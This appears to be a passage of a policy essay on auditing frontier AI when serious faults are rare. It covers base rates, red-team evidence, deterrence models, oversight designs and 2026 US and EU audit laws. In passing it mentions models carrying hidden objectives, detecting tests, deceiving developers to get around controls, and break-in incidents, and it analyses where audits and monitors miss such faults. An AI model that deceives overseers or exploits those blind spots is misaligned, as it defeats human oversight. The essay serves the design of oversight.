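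The independence of two auditors is also hard to prove. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined the same problem in backup software, where engineers hope that separately written programs won't fail together. In their hypothetical case, each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who concluded from this that the versions were independent would estimate the joint failure rate at 3 in 100 million hours, over 300 times too low.

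An auditor who checks the same controls every year can create a blind spot. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and notices 80% of the deficiencies in those it checks. The chance of catching a particular deficiency is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32% a year, and 69% over three years if the auditor chooses the 8 controls afresh each year. If the auditor always checks the same 8, the three-year figure is only about 40%, and a company that knows which 8 can neglect the other 12.

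### Choosing a base rate

The 1% in the worked example is invented, and for frontier AI nobody has a well-supported figure to replace it. The choice matters a great deal, as the same auditors' results show:

| Base rate | After a clean result | After an adverse result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.04% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 11% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 57% |

To estimate a base rate, a reader has to decide which other systems count as similar (the reference class problem). The obvious class for a new model is the developer's previous models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, give the standard formula. After n successes in n trials, someone who started with no opinion should expect the next trial to succeed with probability (n + 1) / (n + 2). If ten earlier models had no serious fault, the chance that the eleventh has one is 1/12, or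 about 8%. Even after 50 models without a serious fault, it would be about 2%.

These numbers assume that the new model belongs to the same population as the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, and a frontier model can do things its predecessors couldn't. The formula also assumes that the earlier models were sound, but usually we know only that nobody has found a fault in them.

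Other industries have better records, but those records cover different failures. Dyck and colleagues' estimate that 10% of large US companies commit securities fraud in an average year might be a starting point for estimating how often AI companies mislead their auditors, but it has no bearing on how often training produces a model with a hidden objective. Aviation's figure of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is even less suitable because it is a design target, not a measurement. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that AI alignment researchers can't calculate a comparable figure because they lack base-rate data, systems that stay the same over time and a workable list of the ways those systems can fail.

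Near misses are more relevant, but their rate depends on what one counts. Anthropic's four break-ins involved about 1 in 69 million of the transcripts it searched, while at least two of the four developers in METR's spring assessment had such an incident in 2026. The rate per transcript is useful for planning a search, and the rate per company is closer to what an insurer or regulator needs. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe from either rate would also require knowing how many near misses occur for each catastrophe, and there has been no AI catastrophe from which to work that out.

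Historical base rates go out of date as AI systems become more capable. Suppose the share of systems with a serious fault rises from 1% to 10% within a year, while audits stay equally accurate. A system with a clean audit now has a 4.5% chance of a serious fault, more than four times the chance for an unaudited system the year before. Such a rise is a real possibility for frontier models if METR was right that the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because they couldn't do much damage.

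Auditors can still be useful to readers who disagree about the base rate. In the worked example, a clean result divides the odds of a fault (faulty systems per sound one) by 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4, and an adverse result multiplies them by 0.60 / 0.05, or 12. These factors depend only on the auditor, so an auditor who has measured them could print them in the report, and each reader could apply them to whatever base rate seems reasonable. When the base rate is as uncertain as it is for frontier AI, readers should try several and see whether their decision changes.

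### How much failure-free testing can establish

A factor of 2.4 is modest. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that more testing would not make it much larger for rare harms: a model that produces a harmful answer to 1 in 10,000 prompts has a 95% chance of a clean result on a 520-prompt test.

Skilled attackers can provide much more evidence about a model's safety than a fixed list of prompts. In Kaur's illustration, a red-teaming campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. Even a campaign of a hundred prompts counts as one trial, because the attacker adapts each prompt to the last. A fixed test aimed at harms of about 1 in 1,000 would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence as the failed campaign. A campaign that succeeds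 equally often against safe and unsafe models provides no evidence, however high its success rate. Developers should therefore report how a red team does against models known to be safe as well as those known to be unsafe.

Aircraft software engineers faced an extreme version of this problem decades ago. The requirement was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that this still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Testing can't confirm a rate this low. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Waiting for the first failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

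Littlewood and Strigini derived a simple rule for what a perfect record is worth. If a system has run for a time T without failing, its failure rate is constant, and the observer has no other information, then

chance of running for a further time t without failing = T / (T + t)

So after any period without a failure, the chance of another equally long period without one is 50%. By this rule, three years of AI use without a catastrophe would leave a 25% chance of one in the fourth year. Most people would consider that too pessimistic, and they may well be right, but their extra confidence must come from something other than the record. In one of the paper's examples, an observer who wants to conclude from a 1,000-hour test that a system will probably run for a million hours without failing must essentially believe this before the test begins.

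Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns too, because the frequent ones show up first. Littlewood and Strigini give data from one command-and-control system, which took about 12 times as much testing to become 3.6 times as reliable. Any repair can also introduce a new fault, so test results from before a repair are weaker evidence of how reliable the system is afterwards.

An AI model can answer millions of test prompts in a day, which may make the comparison with aircraft seem unfair. Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledged that cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests feasible, and denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit. But they thought that once the number of tests is no longer the constraint, the main doubt is whether the test environment and the program that marks the answers can be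 trusted. AI auditors have reached that point. A billion prompts would add little if the model detected that it was being tested or the marking program missed the failures.

One solution is to design the system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that required plants to have separate safety mechanisms, on the assumption that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands. In AI, an auditor can't show that a model will never attack an outside system, but can check whether its test environment has a route to the internet. Anthropic's misconfigured exercises show that this check is needed.

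### The argument that audits are mostly wasted

The rarity of serious failures is sometimes used as a reason not to audit:

1. Few AI systems have serious faults.
2. Auditing a system without a serious fault achieves nothing.
3. Therefore most audits achieve nothing, and the money would do more good elsewhere.

The evidence that faults are rare is weaker than it looks, because many may stay hidden, as perhaps two thirds of corporate frauds do. But even if the true rate is 1%, auditing the other 99% is still useful, because nobody knows beforehand which 10 of the 1,000 systems are faulty, and the auditors can't find the 6 without examining others. A clean result also has some value to a customer, because it cuts the risk that the system is faulty by more than half.

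The argument is much stronger against bad audits. If sensitivity is 10%, a clean result should change a reader's beliefs very little and the money is probably wasted, but the auditors' methods are to blame. The rarity of faults also gives auditors a good reason to choose targets carefully. If a cheap screen could identify 100 systems that contain 8 of the 10 faults, the base rate would be 8% among those and 0.2% among the rest. Auditors should still examine some of the rest at random, or developers will learn how to stay out of the high-risk group.

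### The argument from severe harm

Others accept that nearly all audits will be clean and think they are worthwhile anyway:

1. A serious failure could do enormous harm.
2. Audits find some serious faults in time for companies to fix them.
3. The harm this prevents is worth more than the cost of all the audits, including the clean ones.

Whether an audit programme is worth its cost depends partly on its sensitivity, the share of real faults it detects. Suppose each of the 1,000 audits costs $1 million, each false alarm costs $20 million in delays, and each unfixed fault has a 10% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The audits and false alarms cost about $2 billion in total. Finding and fixing 6 of the 10 faults, a sensitivity of 60%, prevents $6 billion of expected harm, so the programme gains $4 billion. With a sensitivity of 10%, it prevents only $1 billion and loses money. It breaks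 even at 20%, so the severity of the potential harm isn't enough to justify an audit that rarely detects real faults.

False reassurance makes audits less valuable. KiK, the retailer that bought from the Karachi factory, cited the factory's safety certificate as a reason for placing orders there. If companies relax other precautions after a clean audit, and the chance of harm from each missed fault rises from 10% to 15%, the gain from auditing at 60% sensitivity falls from $4 billion to $2 billion. At 10% sensitivity, the loss grows from $1 billion to $5.5 billion.

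The more severe the possible harm, the stronger the evidence needed to release a system. Kaur derives the rule that if releasing an unsafe system is L times as bad as delaying a safe one, a system should be released only when the odds that it is unsafe are below 1/L. With L at 10,000 and a base rate of 1%, the evidence has to cut the odds about a hundredfold, and a clean audit cuts them by a factor of only 2.4. Six clean audits would be enough if their mistakes were unrelated, but no number would be enough given the shared blind spot described earlier. People who support audits because the harm could be catastrophic should therefore be especially reluctant to treat one clean audit as permission to release a system.

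### The argument from deterrence

Audits might also prevent violations that they never get to find:

1. Companies compare what they gain by breaking a rule with the penalty they expect.
2. Audits make the expected penalty larger than the gain.
3. Therefore companies comply, and auditors find little.

The simplest inspection model makes this precise. A company gains g by breaking the rule and pays a penalty p if caught, which happens with probability d. Its expected profit from the violation is g − d × p, so it complies if

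d × p > g

If skipping a safety test saves Brackwell $2 million and the auditor has a 32% chance of catching this, the penalty must exceed $6.25 million to deter it. If the chance is 5%, the penalty must exceed $40 million. The probability d includes every step from detection to punishment, so if the regulator penalises only half of the violations it hears about, both figures double. *Timely inspection and deterrence* analyses agreements under which inspectors must detect a violation within a critical period. Similarly, discovering a dangerous AI release after it has done damage would be too late.

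Premises like these are plausible, and some good evidence supports them. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2016), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, studied a Brazilian programme that audits municipalities at random. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made subsequent legal action 20% more likely. In their model, most of the reduction comes from a greater perceived threat of consequences other than losing elections. An 8% reduction is useful but falls far short of making violations rare.

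The model is less reassuring if the inspector also responds to incentives. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes the standard version, in which an inspection costs the inspector k and catching a violation earns a reward r. Inspecting is worthwhile only if the share of violators exceeds k/r, and violating is worthwhile only if the share of inspections is below g/p, the gain from violating divided by the penalty. In equilibrium, both shares equal these thresholds, so if k is a fifth of r, 20% of companies violate. Doubling the penalty halves the rate of inspection but leaves violations at 20%, because inspectors inspect less as soon as companies violate less.

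This "paradox of penalties" is disputed. Ishikawa and Fontanari find that in finite populations whose members copy whoever is doing well, high penalties and penalties barely above the gain both suppress violations, while intermediate ones work worst. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies the idea to AI systems that check one another, cites other work that questions whether the paradox holds in repeated play. A more practical answer is to have inspectors announce a strategy and commit to it, an approach Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) discuss in *Inspection games*. If the law fixes a rate of inspection above g/p, inspectors can't inspect less when violations fall, and complying remains the better choice.

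Companies must also believe the threat of an audit. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) notes that the simple threshold assumes a committed audit policy that companies can observe, and that they otherwise respond to the probability they believe in. In the model in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2025), a company that hasn't seen an audit for some time comes to suspect that the inspector can't carry one out, and may start breaking the rules even while the inspector is trying as hard as possible. Even a clean audit counters that suspicion, because it shows that the inspector can still carry one out. Lukyanov also cites models in which undetected violations lower the company's opinion of the inspector and lead to more fraud. A period with few findings may therefore be the start of a rise in violations.

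Penalties can deter only what companies choose to do. A developer facing a penalty may run more tests or monitor its agents more closely, but the penalty can't deter a fault that nobody at the company knows about. For such faults, the gain from care is indirect and probably smaller than the formula suggests.

A low number of findings is not evidence that audits deter violations, because auditors who miss most violations also report few. A surprise repeat audit of a random sample would show whether violations are rare, but not whether audits are the reason. To test for deterrence, the regulator would need to vary the audits at random, as Brazil did, and compare how companies behave afterwards.

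## What rare failures imply for oversight bodies

An oversight body has to choose a form of oversight without knowing how common serious faults are or how well auditors detect them. The main options for AI depend on different assumptions about both.

| Form of oversight | When it works best | Main cost | Usual way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit of every company | An ordinary audit detects a good share of faults | Many clean audits | Shallow work gives false reassurance |
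| Deep audits of a few | Ordinary audits miss most faults, and someone can guess where the faults are | Expert time | The fault is in a company nobody picked |
| Permanent supervisors | Faults appear and change within weeks | Skilled permanent staff | Supervisors become too friendly, or see a fault and don't act |
| Incident reports, investigators and whistleblowers | Small failures come before large ones | Low until something happens | The first failure is the catastrophe, or nobody reports the small ones |
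| Proof of safety before release | Faults are common or extremely harmful | Delays to sound systems | A bad proof passes, or nothing can pass |

### A yearly audit for every company

Illinois has the first state law requiring independent audits of frontier AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, and that it goes further than similar laws in California and New York by requiring an independent audit every year. From January 2028, the requirement applies to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

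Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer hires and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, although the developer can require the auditor to read documents on the premises and take no notes. The audit report must describe the method, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest, details that earlier reports on frontier models often left out. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe and justify the redactions as far as confidentiality allows.

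The criteria are weaker. The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the part of the act on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risk. The act lists ten subjects a framework must address but lets the developer decide what to say about them, so a developer with a vague framework will have an easier audit than one with a demanding framework. An audit like this could be good at discovering that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but very bad at discovering a hidden objective in a model. Its sensitivity to skipped tests might therefore be well above the 20% at which the earlier example broke even, while its sensitivity to hidden objectives is well below it.

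The fines are also small, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even if detection were certain, a first fine alone couldn't deter a developer from skipping a test that costs $2 million. For any company the act covers, $1 million is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue, so bad publicity will probably matter more than the fine.

Nothing in the act stops a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one, as plants in Gujarat could. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can ask for access to the audit report, but the developer may redact trade secrets, so the state may not see all of it. Illinois could then be in the same position as the British committee that asked Anthropic for METR's full report.

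### Deep audits of a few

Suppose a regulator has $1 billion to spend on 1,000 systems, 10 of which have a serious fault. It could give every system a $1 million audit with a sensitivity of 20%, or give 100 systems a $10 million audit with a sensitivity of 80%.

| Plan | Faulty systems audited | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audits of all 1,000 | 10 | 2 |
| Deep audits of 100 chosen at random | 1 | 0.8 |
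| Deep audits of 100 chosen by a good screen | 8 | 6.4 |

Deep audits of randomly chosen systems do worst here because they cost ten times as much as ordinary audits but are only four times as sensitive. They would do better than ordinary audits of every system if ordinary audits had a sensitivity below 8%. Choosing systems for deep audits by risk beats auditing every system only if the screen puts more than 2.5 of the 10 faulty systems among the 100 selected, which is over two and a half times as many as random selection would be expected to include.

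The choice therefore depends on how much ordinary audits miss, and for frontier AI nobody has a good estimate. A regulator could get one by repeating a few ordinary audits in depth and comparing the results, so some deep audits are worth paying for even when they aren't the best way to find faults.

There are so few frontier developers that the regulator hardly needs to choose between them. If it audited two companies out of six at random each year, each company would have about a 30% chance of going unaudited for three years. It would do better to visit all six and choose at random what to examine in depth, such as a training run, a monitoring system or a month of internal logs. A company that doesn't know which part the auditors will ask for can't prepare only that part, as the managers in Karachi reportedly did with their fire extinguishers. The auditors would still need to run directed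 searches for rare incidents.

### Permanent supervisors

A thorough yearly audit can still come at the wrong time. The activity that led to the Hugging Face break-in began in May 2026, and the attack peaked in mid-July. A short audit of OpenAI on a random date that year would have had roughly a one-in-six chance of falling within that period.

Supervisors who are always present get more chances. If a fault persists and each monthly check has only a 10% chance of catching it, then

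chance of catching it within a year = 1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 72%

This assumes that the supervisors have no blind spot for this kind of fault.

Unlike bank supervisors, the evaluators now at Anthropic and OpenAI are there by invitation. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would come much closer to the banking model by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the draft had one Republican backer in early December and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

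Banking also shows that presence and legal powers aren't enough for effective oversight. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the US Federal Reserve reviewed its own supervision and found that its staff had identified some of the bank's weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Those weaknesses would still count as detected, so the share of problems a supervisor detects is a poor measure of how much harm it prevents.

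Staffing is likely to be the main cost. Supervisors need to understand training runs nearly as well as the people who conduct them, and AI companies compete to hire people with that expertise. Rotating staff to keep them independent would add to the cost.

### Incident reports, investigators and whistleblowers

An incident system records failures after they happen, so it doesn't require an estimate of the base rate. It does depend on small failures coming before large ones. If ten near misses precede a catastrophe and each has an independent 20% chance of reaching the regulator, the chance that the regulator hears of at least one is 89%, compared with 20% if there is only one near miss.

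The Illinois act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a developer that never searches its records may have nothing to report. Anthropic's fourth break-in happened in January 2026, and its staff didn't find it until August.

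A system that depends on near misses loses much of its value if companies don't have to report them, and the Illinois act wouldn't cover many of them. Most of its definition of a reportable incident concerns death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened, and a catastrophe means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the act closely follows California's definitions. OpenAI had no duty to report the Hugging Face break-in under California's law, so it probably wouldn't have had one under the Illinois act either.

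The act requires state officials to review the reports and lets the attorney general sue, but it doesn't create a body of investigators who can enter a company and demand evidence. METR's investigators had to rely on OpenAI's invitations, and they couldn't examine why OpenAI took a week to notice the attack. A permanent investigation body could have asked about that delay. It would cost little in years with few incidents, though it would still need to keep skilled staff.

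The act protects whistleblowers fairly well but, oddly, doesn't cover reports to the auditor. Large developers must set up an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. Developers also can't punish "covered employees", whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, for reporting a serious danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company. An engineer outside the safety team isn't a covered employee and would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Legislators could easily extend the act's protection to reports made to the auditor, and they have good reason to, since tips expose far more corporate fraud than external auditors do.

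### Proof of safety before release

A duty to prove safety requires a developer to make a convincing case before releasing a system, and to wait if the evidence is inconclusive. American drug companies work under a similar rule. The other forms of oversight usually let a developer release a system unless someone finds a problem.

To see when the stricter rule is worth its cost, suppose it stops 95% of faulty systems, but also 30% of sound ones, because their developers can't make a convincing case. Ordinary audits, by comparison, catch 60% of faulty systems and wrongly flag 5% of sound ones. As before, there are 1,000 systems, each review costs $1 million, delaying a sound system costs $20 million, and each faulty system on the market causes $1 billion of expected harm. The table shows the harm prevented minus the costs.

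| | Ordinary audits | Proof before release |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of systems are faulty | $4.0 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 1% are faulty, and the harm is ten times as large | $58 billion | $88 billion |
| 0.1% are faulty, with the original harm | −$1.4 billion | −$6.0 billion |

These figures are invented, but the pattern is general. The stricter rule is most useful when a failure would cause severe harm. It does worst when faults are rare, because it then delays so many sound systems. People who disagree about requiring proof may therefore disagree only about how bad a failure could be, not about how reliable auditors are.

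Testing alone can't establish that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, so a regulator that strictly requires such evidence might never approve a frontier model. A more lenient regulator might approve a model on the basis of a well-written but wrong argument, and the public would then trust the model more than if nobody had approved it.

The EU has a mild version of this duty. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce any systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Under the code, a developer goes ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable, and it sends its reasoning to the EU's AI Office. Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already known to be safe enough or the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The developer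 appoints these evaluators, and it must publish summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce the risk. The developer also sets and applies the threshold for acceptable risk, so its duty is closer to explaining its decision than to proving that the risk is acceptable.

### Rules about the auditors

Other American measures are mostly about who may do the auditing. They differ a great deal in how much they require.

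| Measure | Status | What it requires | Who pays | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from January 2028 | Large frontier developers hire an auditor each year | The developer | A summary and a redacted report |
| California SB 813 | Law, with criteria due by January 2028 | The state sets criteria for approving auditors | The assessed company may pay | The criteria |
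| California AB 1405 | Law, with a register from January 2029 | Auditors who check controls needed to comply with state law must register | The auditee may pay for the audit, and auditors pay a yearly fee | Auditors' details, but not their reports |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law, with a study due in November 2026 | A commission studies whether to create a similar scheme | The state | A report to legislators |
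| White House accord | Voluntary | Six companies hire an auditor by December 31, 2026 | The companies do the hiring | The deadlines don't mention publication |

Neither of California's two laws requires any company to have an audit. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state will designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks, and can suspend one for conflicts of interest, poor records or lapses in cybersecurity. An early draft would have let developers use certification as a defence in lawsuits over harm, and a later one would have had courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant but not conclusive. This was a good change, because a single clean audit in the earlier example cut the odds of a serious fault by a factor of only 2.4.

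The companion law lost a useful protection before it passed. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with an auditee for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. It also bars people from auditing work they were responsible for at the company during the previous 12 months, and it requires auditors to list any important gaps in their evidence or access.

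State officials estimated that an earlier version of the register would cost $5–10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1405* mentions a trade group's concern that audits are costly and the industry is still developing.

Virginia is further behind. The General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) orders only a feasibility study of such a framework, for which the legislature set aside $25,000. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supported the California bills, expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study works as intended.

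*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the federal accord of September 2026 as self-regulation. The companies later agreed to specific dates, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by January 31, 2027. The hiring deadline is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards the auditors could check. No date is set for finishing the audits.

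Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does have this gap. It would apparently let an auditor assess controls that the auditor helped a company design. AB 1405 forbids this for the audits it covers.

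### Universal audits and duties to respond

Brundage and colleagues make the best-known case for auditing every frontier developer, and they want the audits to become more thorough over time. In *The Launch of AVERI*, which introduces a think tank he cofounded to promote such audits, Brundage argues that people can support them without agreeing about extinction risk. Outside checks are normal for electrical products, and he thinks it would be strange to demand less of AI. Universal audits could also reassure each company that its competitors aren't gaining an advantage by cutting corners. He thinks government approval before release will rarely, if ever, be right for AI.

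The best reply is that there aren't enough good auditors. If a proper audit of one developer took ten people six months, auditing six developers every year would take 30 person-years of work annually, nearly the full capacity of METR's staff of about 35. A legal deadline doesn't increase the number of qualified auditors, so companies may hire whoever is available. Brundage himself worries about auditors "churning out zillions of low-grade audits" to meet unrealistic deadlines.

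He proposes a body like the PCAOB, with the power to impose fines or withdraw accreditation. None of the state laws creates routine inspections of auditors. California can investigate a registered auditor after a complaint, but AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report only to the auditee. Most people who might complain about a poor audit will therefore never see it, and a company that paid for a lenient audit has no reason to complain.

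Casper and his coauthors at the Belfer Center focus more on what happens after an audit. They compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. Such mechanisms would address a gap in the Illinois act, which requires the auditor to recommend improvements where they apply but does not explicitly require the developer to adopt them or explain why it won't. The EU already requires large platforms to report what they did about their auditors' recommendations.

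If serious faults are rare, oversight bodies would do better to require a public answer to each finding within a fixed time than to require companies to fix every finding. In the earlier example, with a 1% base rate, only 6 of about 56 adverse results were correct, so companies that had to fix them all would spend most of their effort on faults that didn't exist. A public answer takes little effort even when the finding is wrong. A more accurate second test would follow, and the developer would have to fix only the faults it confirmed. The auditor would then check the repairs.

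### Who has to prove what

Some campaigners against extinction risk think that evaluations do more harm than good. They argue that outside evaluators have shifted the burden of proof onto the public by accepting that companies may continue until someone shows that a particular model is dangerous. The campaigners think companies should have to prove that their work is safe, because leading experts disagree about whether AI could kill everyone, and in any other field that much doubt would be a reason to stop. They also say that an evaluation matters only if the law makes someone act on a bad result.

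In its October review, METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low but found the company's case for this inadequate. If the developer has to prove safety, that finding is a reason to stop a release, at least until the developer makes a better case. It is not a reason if critics have to prove danger. Illinois law puts the burden of proof on critics, since even a very bad audit doesn't block a release.

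Evaluators reasonably reply that somebody has to judge the proof. A duty to prove safety would mean little if only the developer's own employees could assess the evidence. The history of American drug regulation supports their argument. When Congress required drug companies to prove effectiveness as well as safety in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, the drug regulator had already been reviewing safety evidence for more than twenty years. Legislators may also find it easier to require audits once people know how to do them.

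The campaigners have the better argument about the burden of proof when failures could be catastrophic, because wrongly releasing a system would then be much worse than wrongly delaying it. Their argument for abandoning evaluations is weaker, because a stricter law would need more evaluators. They would still be right to object if a company used a favourable evaluation to argue that a stricter law was unnecessary.

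### When checking becomes ritual

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that audits had spread through British public life without much evidence that they worked. Auditors often couldn't judge the quality of teaching or medical care directly, so they checked whether an organisation had systems for controlling quality. Organisations responded by producing the records auditors wanted. Audits could then become a ritual that comforted people whether or not the work had improved.

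AI audits show some of the same tendencies. Favourable conclusions about systemic risk on large platforms in the EU mostly meant that the platform had a documented process. An earlier draft of California's SB 813 defined a covered audit as an assessment of whether an AI system meets minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The final law defines it as an audit of "internal controls, processes, or systems", which an auditor could complete without testing a model.

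Plants in Gujarat polluted less after honest audits, and random audits in Brazil reduced corruption. These results are the strongest evidence against Power's pessimism about audits. In both cases, auditors examined actual pollution or spending as well as paperwork, and a bad result could have consequences. Checking controls isn't always a ritual either, since somebody needs to find out who can stop a training run and whether the monitors work.

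A regulator could test whether an audit of controls still detects lapses by planting a harmless one at a developer. With the agreement of one senior manager, it could arrange for a monitor to be switched off on a few machines or a test result to go missing, then see whether the next audit reports it. A few such trials each year would not measure the auditor's sensitivity precisely, but missing every planted lapse would give the regulator good reason to question the auditor's work.
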